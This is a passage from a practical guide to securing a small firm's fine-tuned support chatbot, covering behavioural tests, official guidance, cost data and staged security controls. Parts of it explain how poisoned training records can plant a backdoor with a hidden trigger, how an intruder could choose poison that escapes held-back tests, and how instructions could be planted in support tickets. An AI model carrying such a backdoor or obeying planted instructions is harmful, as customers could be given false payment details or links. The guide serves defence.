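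A behavioural test asks the model questions and checks its answers. Before the retrained model, release 9, goes into service, the firm can run several kinds of test:

- questions with one correct answer, such as where a refund goes
- a few hundred recent messages from real customers
- requests that the chatbot should refuse
- questions based on the 70 altered records, including any unusual phrases in them

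The firm has the last group only because it kept the evidence. The engineers should also run the same questions on release 8, on an isolated machine. If release 8 outputs the web address and release 9 doesn't, they have good evidence that the retraining worked. If neither model does, the questions may not be triggering the behaviour.

Tests are much better at finding faults that affect many answers than at finding rare ones. If a firm tests 600 randomly chosen customer messages and gets no bad answers, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of similar messages would produce one. This limit comes from a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of tests. A chatbot that answers 10,000 messages a month could therefore still give up to 50 bad answers a month.

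The calculation applies only to messages like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger ordinary customers never type. If the held-back questions were in the same bucket as the training data, the intruder may also have read them and chosen poison that doesn't change the model's answers to them. The firm should keep a second set of questions in another account and use it only for final tests.

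The firm can release version 9 to its own staff and a few hotels first, keeping release 7 ready to replace it. A few days of real use will expose common faults that the tests missed, but probably not a trigger known only to the attacker. The booking software should therefore keep blocking bank account numbers and unapproved web addresses in the chatbot's answers, even if the new model does well in its tests.

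## Which controls should a firm without a security team adopt first?

Setting up all the controls described so far would take one engineer at the example firm about three weeks. Neither engineer can stop work on the booking software for that long, so the firm must decide which controls to adopt first. Most government guidance leaves that decision to the reader.

### What the official guides ask for

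The joint guidance that NCSC New Zealand published on 6 March 2026 covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Its most useful feature for a small firm is a plain question for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A founder can put these questions to a supplier without understanding the technology. The answers are harder to act on, because NCSC New Zealand lists dozens of measures, from hashing files to training several models on different datasets and comparing them. It tells organisations to choose among these using their own risk assessment, and expects their security staff to consult more detailed frameworks, but the example firm has no security staff. The guidance does say that prevention often works better than detection for risks to data, which helps a firm decide what to adopt first.

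*AI Data Security*, which American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued in May 2025, is narrower. It recommends that organisations track where data came from, check it with hashes, sign approved versions, encrypt the data and limit who can access it. A small firm can do most of this, though a few items, such as quantum-resistant signatures and certified storage devices, suit large organisations better.

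NIST, the US standards agency, is still writing two more detailed guides. One of them, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and in November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The new name follows a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence".) The draft ranks its recommendations, which a small firm needs, but in April NIST was still considering whether to keep three priority levels, add a fourth, rank by something else or drop the ranking, according to the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

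NIST's other project adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project has so far produced a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline covers predictive AI, and the volume on generative AI, which would apply to a chatbot, is still to come. The April slides also state that the method assumes an organisation-wide security programme and some familiarity with the catalogue. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, so the example firm loses nothing by waiting.

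The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme takes the opposite approach. It has five controls, and a firm either passes or fails:

- firewalls
- secure configuration
- security updates
- control of user accounts
- protection against malware

The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that the scheme's designers considered many more controls but knew that each one would make certification harder and more expensive. According to the *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, since April 2026 a firm fails automatically if it leaves two-factor login off on any cloud service that offers it, or takes more than 14 days to install a critical update.

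A seven-day wait for new package releases fits within the 14-day limit, but a monthly rebuild of the training image doesn't, so a certified firm has to rebuild sooner when a critical fix affects that image.

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) is the best starting point of these guides. It covers all cloud services but not the custom parts of web applications, and it recommends backups without requiring them. A firm could still pass with poisoned training data and a model it had never checked.

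### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act can apply to firms outside the EU that offer AI systems there. For a hotel-support chatbot, the main duty is to tell people they are talking to a machine. This duty was scheduled to start on 2 August 2026. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have much heavier duties, including protection against data poisoning. These were due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to December 2027. A firm with a high-risk system should confirm the current date with a lawyer. Light fine-tuning normally doesn't make a firm responsible for the starting model as a whole.

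The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. A service that customers use only through a website is mostly outside it, but an app that they install is usually covered. Under the Act, manufacturers must report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including security updates and a list of the software's components, apply from 11 December 2027.

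### What small firms do now

The best figures on ordinary security come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026). Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, including 507 with 10 to 49 employees. Of these small businesses, 46% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. Phishing was by far the most common kind across businesses of all sizes.

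Most businesses had malware protection (81%) and firewalls (74%), but only 47% required two-factor login. Among small businesses, 22% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Among businesses of any size that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had any process for managing AI security risks.

Small businesses also struggled to keep up their security practices. The share that had carried out a risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. Both returned to roughly their levels two years earlier, so the previous year's rise may have been a blip. A sample of 507 gives a margin of error of at least four percentage points, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticised the survey for not explaining such uncertainty plainly.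 Still, the drop is a good reason to prefer controls that need little upkeep.

Much less is known about how small firms protect their training pipelines. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) measured related practices at nine companies, but seven had thousands of employees and all took security unusually seriously. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more worried about attacks on AI models. A background in machine learning made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a larger interview study in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks it named, which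 included poisoning.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers often lack clear, practical guidance, and proposes a public collection of resources with a short "Start here" section. Until somebody writes that section, a small firm has to put together its own.

### Whether basic controls reduce incidents

The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. According to NCSC, the figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. An earlier figure, based on claims from 2022, was 80%. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) says this earlier figure came from a comparison with uncertified organisations holding the same insurance policy.

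Neither figure shows how much certification itself helps, because certified firms differ from others in ways that affect claims:

- **Careful firms are more likely to apply.** Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Most holders thought they would have adopted the controls anyway.
- Insurers often turn away applicants with weak security, which makes insured firms look safer than average.
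- **Better-protected firms may notice more attacks.** This makes them look worse in surveys, though probably not in claims.
- Some firms improve their security only after a break-in, so good controls can appear alongside a bad record.

NCSC describes a large wealth-management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with an outside technical test. Security incidents fell by about 80%. This is better evidence than the claims figures because the firms didn't all volunteer, but the company may have made other changes at the same time, and there was no comparison group.

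Studies that adjust for differences between firms find weaker effects. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), an analysis of Canadian businesses, found no significant link between certification and incidents. Insured firms were about four percentage points less likely to report an incident, but this result was borderline statistically significant. Firms with one or two security employees appeared more likely to report incidents, probably because they detected more of them or had hired staff after an attack. In Germany, insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%, according to a survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The same work notes that most scholars doubt that insurers improve security, partly because insurance money can encourage criminals.

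*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed 45 past incidents and examined what other measures could have added to the scheme. Logging and monitoring would have helped block part of the attack in 26 of them, staff education in 23 and encryption in 9. These figures assume that each control is set up properly, which many firms fail to do. IASME's auditors found that a few firms had installed missing updates only on the machines chosen for testing.

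Basic controls very probably reduce ordinary break-ins, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. None of this evidence measures tampering with models.

### What an attack costs

The UK survey shows much lower breach costs than the insurers' claims data. In the survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach was £0, and only about 5% of micro and small businesses put it at £4,000 or more. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports an average claim of $116,000 at the insurer Coalition in 2025. The survey includes every phishing email that a firm considers an attack, while firms claim only for losses that exceed their deductible.

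Coalition, which covers more than 100,000 policyholders, had a claim rate of 1.54%. Multiplying that rate by the average claim gives about $1,800 per policyholder a year. This figure combines firms of different sizes and leaves out lost customers and staff time, but it suggests that a small firm should hesitate to spend tens of thousands of dollars on security products.

Trends in insurance claims are a poor guide to whether the danger is growing. Chubb's average claim from small and medium-sized firms fell from roughly $215,000 in 2024 to $142,000 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). But Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the number and size of claims from such firms in Europe and the UK.

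Coalition (2026) adds that most claims involve criminals who take over a business email account or trick staff into sending money. The example firm should therefore protect its email accounts on the first day. It should also require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, a rule that costs nothing.

### The first day

The hours and prices in the next three tables are estimates for the example firm, based on work by an engineer who already knows its systems. The tests matter as much as the settings, as LiteLLM's unrevoked key showed.

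| Control | Attack it interrupts | Setup | Monthly upkeep | Price | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke exposed or unexplained keys | Use of a leaked key, as at LiteLLM in October | 2 hours | 15 minutes | Free | The system refuses the old key |
| Passkeys or two-factor login for email, code, cloud and helpdesk | Phishing and stolen passwords | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | About $200 for four hardware keys | A login with only the password fails |
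| Separate owner accounts | An everyday token that can switch off approval rules, as at LiteLLM | 1 hour | None | Free | An everyday account can't change a rule |
| Private storage that keeps old versions | Open buckets; overwritten data | 30 minutes | None | About $4 a month | A stranger's browser can't open a file; an engineer can restore an overwritten one |
| Administration pages off the internet | Takeovers like those of Ray clusters | 1 hour | 15 minutes | Free | The page doesn't load on a phone without Wi-Fi |
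| No keys on machines that open outside files | Theft of credentials through a dataset, as at Hugging Face | 1 hour | 15 minutes | Free | A search of the machine's settings and metadata service finds no credentials |

This comes to eight hours. If there isn't time for everything, the firm should revoke keys and protect logins first, because those steps protect every other system it uses.

### The first month

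| Control | Attack it interrupts | Setup | Monthly upkeep | Price | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file, seven-day wait and pinned build actions | Malicious new releases, such as LiteLLM's in March | 3 hours | 1 hour | Free | Installation stops after someone alters a hash in a copy of the lock file |
| Short-lived build credentials, for the main branch only; old secrets deleted | Theft of build secrets through a side branch, as at LiteLLM in October | 9 hours | 30 minutes | Free, unless GitHub requires a better plan | A job on a side branch can't get a token |
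| GPU quotas; blocks on unused regions and hosted models | Theft of AI computing with stolen keys | 4 hours | 15 minutes | Free | A call to a blocked model fails |
| Exact model revisions, safetensors only, remote code off | Fake models like those JFrog found | 2 hours | 15 minutes | Free | The download job rejects a pickle file |
| Manifest check at deployment | Changes to the model after approval | 5 hours | 30 minutes | Free | The server rejects a copy with one altered byte |
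| Filter for bank accounts and unapproved links in answers | False payment details from a poisoned model | 4 hours | 15 minutes | Free | The filter blocks an invented account number |
| Decoy keys and the six alerts | Intruders who have already got in | 12 hours | 30 minutes | A few dollars a month | Phones ring when an engineer adds a dummy administrator or tries a decoy |

The month's work takes 39 hours. The lock file comes first because it is free, needs little attention and would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases. The answer filter comes before any search for poisoned data because it works even if the firm never finds the trigger.

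### The first quarter

| Control | Attack it interrupts | Setup | Monthly upkeep | Price | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds that hold no secrets | A compromised tool in the build, such as Trivy | 8 hours | 15 minutes | Free | The test job's list of secrets is empty |
| One approved training image | Malicious packages fetched at the start of a run | 4 hours | 15 minutes | Under $5 a month | Training works with the package index blocked |
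| Separate cloud accounts; no internet access for training | Spread from one machine to the rest, as at Hugging Face | 12 hours | 30 minutes | Free | The training machine can't open a website or write to production |
| Disposable import machine | Hostile datasets and models | 12 hours | 15 minutes | A few dollars per import | The machine can't reach a website or obtain credentials |
| Contributor names, phrase list and sampled reading | Poisoned support records | 6 hours | 2.5 hours | Free | The script finds an odd phrase planted in ten records of a test copy |
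| Comparison with the last approved model | Biased answers | 8 hours | 30 minutes | Under $20 per release | The script finds a company name that a test prompt told the model to mention |
| Signed releases and provenance records | A forged manifest; doubt about what trained a model | 6 hours | 15 minutes | Free | The server rejects a release signed from the wrong account |
| Locked copy of the logs | Deleted evidence, as at LiteLLM | 4 hours | 15 minutes | A few dollars a month | An administrator can't delete an entry |
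| Practice recovery | Slow or botched restoration | 4 hours | 15 minutes | A few dollars | An old release works on a spare machine |

These nine controls take 64 hours to set up, which brings total setup to 111 hours and total upkeep to a little over nine hours a month. Reading support records accounts for more than a quarter of the upkeep, assuming a release every two months. A busy firm will be tempted to skip it, so the founder should schedule it for a support agent.

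The firm should change the schedule when events require it. If an engineer wants to import a dataset from an unfamiliar source in the second week, the firm has to set up the disposable machine first.

At $60 an hour, the first day and month together cost about $2,800 in staff time, and the quarter costs another $3,800. The first two stages are worthwhile for almost any firm that keeps customer data in the cloud, while the third makes sense mainly for a firm that expects to keep training models.

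### What to buy, leave to a provider or postpone

The firm should buy hardware keys, and an outside monitoring service if it can find one that will act at night. A British firm could also consider Cyber Essentials certification. Forensic Control (2026), which sells certification, lists a fee of £440 plus tax for 10 to 49 users and £1,600 plus tax for the Plus version. Eligible firms with turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of insurance with their certification. That would cover only a small part of an average Coalition claim, so the firm may want a larger policy. Before buying one, the founder should ask whether it pays for retraining a model or for harm caused by a chatbot's answers.

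A cloud provider can maintain the firm's training machines and store its logs, but the firm itself has to decide who may change records, which model to trust and when to release it.

Several measures can wait until a customer or regulator asks for them. One is certification to ISO 27001, the best-known international security standard, which costs a very small business about £6,000 and a large organisation up to £30,000, according to ICAEW, a British accountants' body. Others are confidential computing, private package mirrors, automated searches for backdoor triggers and formal AI bills of materials, although NCSC New Zealand recommends the last of these.

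### The case against training models at all

A sceptic could reasonably object that a firm of twelve shouldn't be doing any of this. It could pay for a hosted model, send the firm's help articles with each question, and never handle weights, GPU machines or training data. The provider has security staff on duty at weekends. The UK survey suggests that small firms struggle to maintain even a written policy, and Appel finds that security frameworks demand training that practitioners often lack. On this view, the firm will abandon a nine-hour monthly routine in its first busy season.

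The example firm should try a hosted model with its help articles before it trains a model of its own. If it then trains one, it should test both on the same questions. If the trained model isn't clearly better, the firm has no reason to maintain a training pipeline.

But outsourcing saves only 31 of the 111 setup hours and about four of the nine monthly hours, by the estimates above. Without training, the firm could drop the rules for downloaded models, the disposable import machine, the training image, the checks on support records, the signing of its own models and the precautions for machines that open outside files. The remaining controls protect logins, keys, packages, the system prompt and the release process, and the firm needs them even with a hosted model. xAI's trouble with Grok came from a changed prompt, and a thief can run up a bill on a hosted model as easily as on a rented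 GPU.

Hosted fine-tuning is a weaker compromise. The provider runs the machines, but the training records can still be poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted one of their backdoors through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The firm usually can't download the resulting weights, so it can't hash them or keep a copy in case the provider withdraws the model. Providers also suffer break-ins, as Hugging Face did.

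A firm without a security team can sensibly start with a hosted model and no training, then move to a managed training service if tests justify it. It should run its own GPU machines only if it has a need that neither can meet. Help articles are safer reference material than old support tickets, because a customer could have put instructions for the chatbot in a ticket.

### A firm that handles health data

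If the firm instead sold appointment software to clinics, an attacker who copied patients' messages would harm people even without altering the messages. The firm should therefore bring forward separate cloud accounts, blocked outbound connections and locked logs to the first week, and finish them before it uploads any records. This adds about 16 hours of work to that week. The firm also needs a contract that allows the provider to process health data. In the United States, the law often requires a specific signed agreement, which rules out most GPU marketplaces.

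Next, the firm should reduce what the model can reveal. NCSC New Zealand recommends removing identifying details that training doesn't need, and using synthetic records based on real ones for sensitive content. Neither step fully prevents a model from disclosing its training data. Furukawa and Oprea found less leakage when training covered only the replies, so the firm should use that setting from its first run.

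Wrong answers are more dangerous too. A clinician should read the samples and write the test questions, and the chatbot should pass questions about symptoms or medicines to a person. If the product gives medical advice, European law may treat it as a medical device and a high-risk AI system, so the firm should consult a lawyer before hiring another engineer.

### A firm that publishes models

A firm that publishes models can pass an attack on to everyone who downloads them, so its model hub account is as valuable to an attacker as LiteLLM's PyPI account was. Such a firm needs signed releases, provenance records and approval by a second person earlier, in the first month and before its first upload. The customer-facing answer filter can wait.

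The publishing credential should work for only one repository, expire quickly and be inaccessible to the training job. The firm should post each release's hash and signing identity on its own website, which should use a different login from the hub. It should also ask someone outside the firm to check a download using only the public instructions. This check takes half an hour and finds missing steps that the engineers no longer notice.

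The firm also needs a way to withdraw a bad release. Deleting it from the hub won't remove copies that others have made, as happened with the malicious model that stayed available on Ollama, so the firm needs a public security page and a list of customers to warn. If the firm sells software containing the model in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act may require it to send a warning within 24 hours. Drafting the notice in advance will give the engineers more time for the repair.
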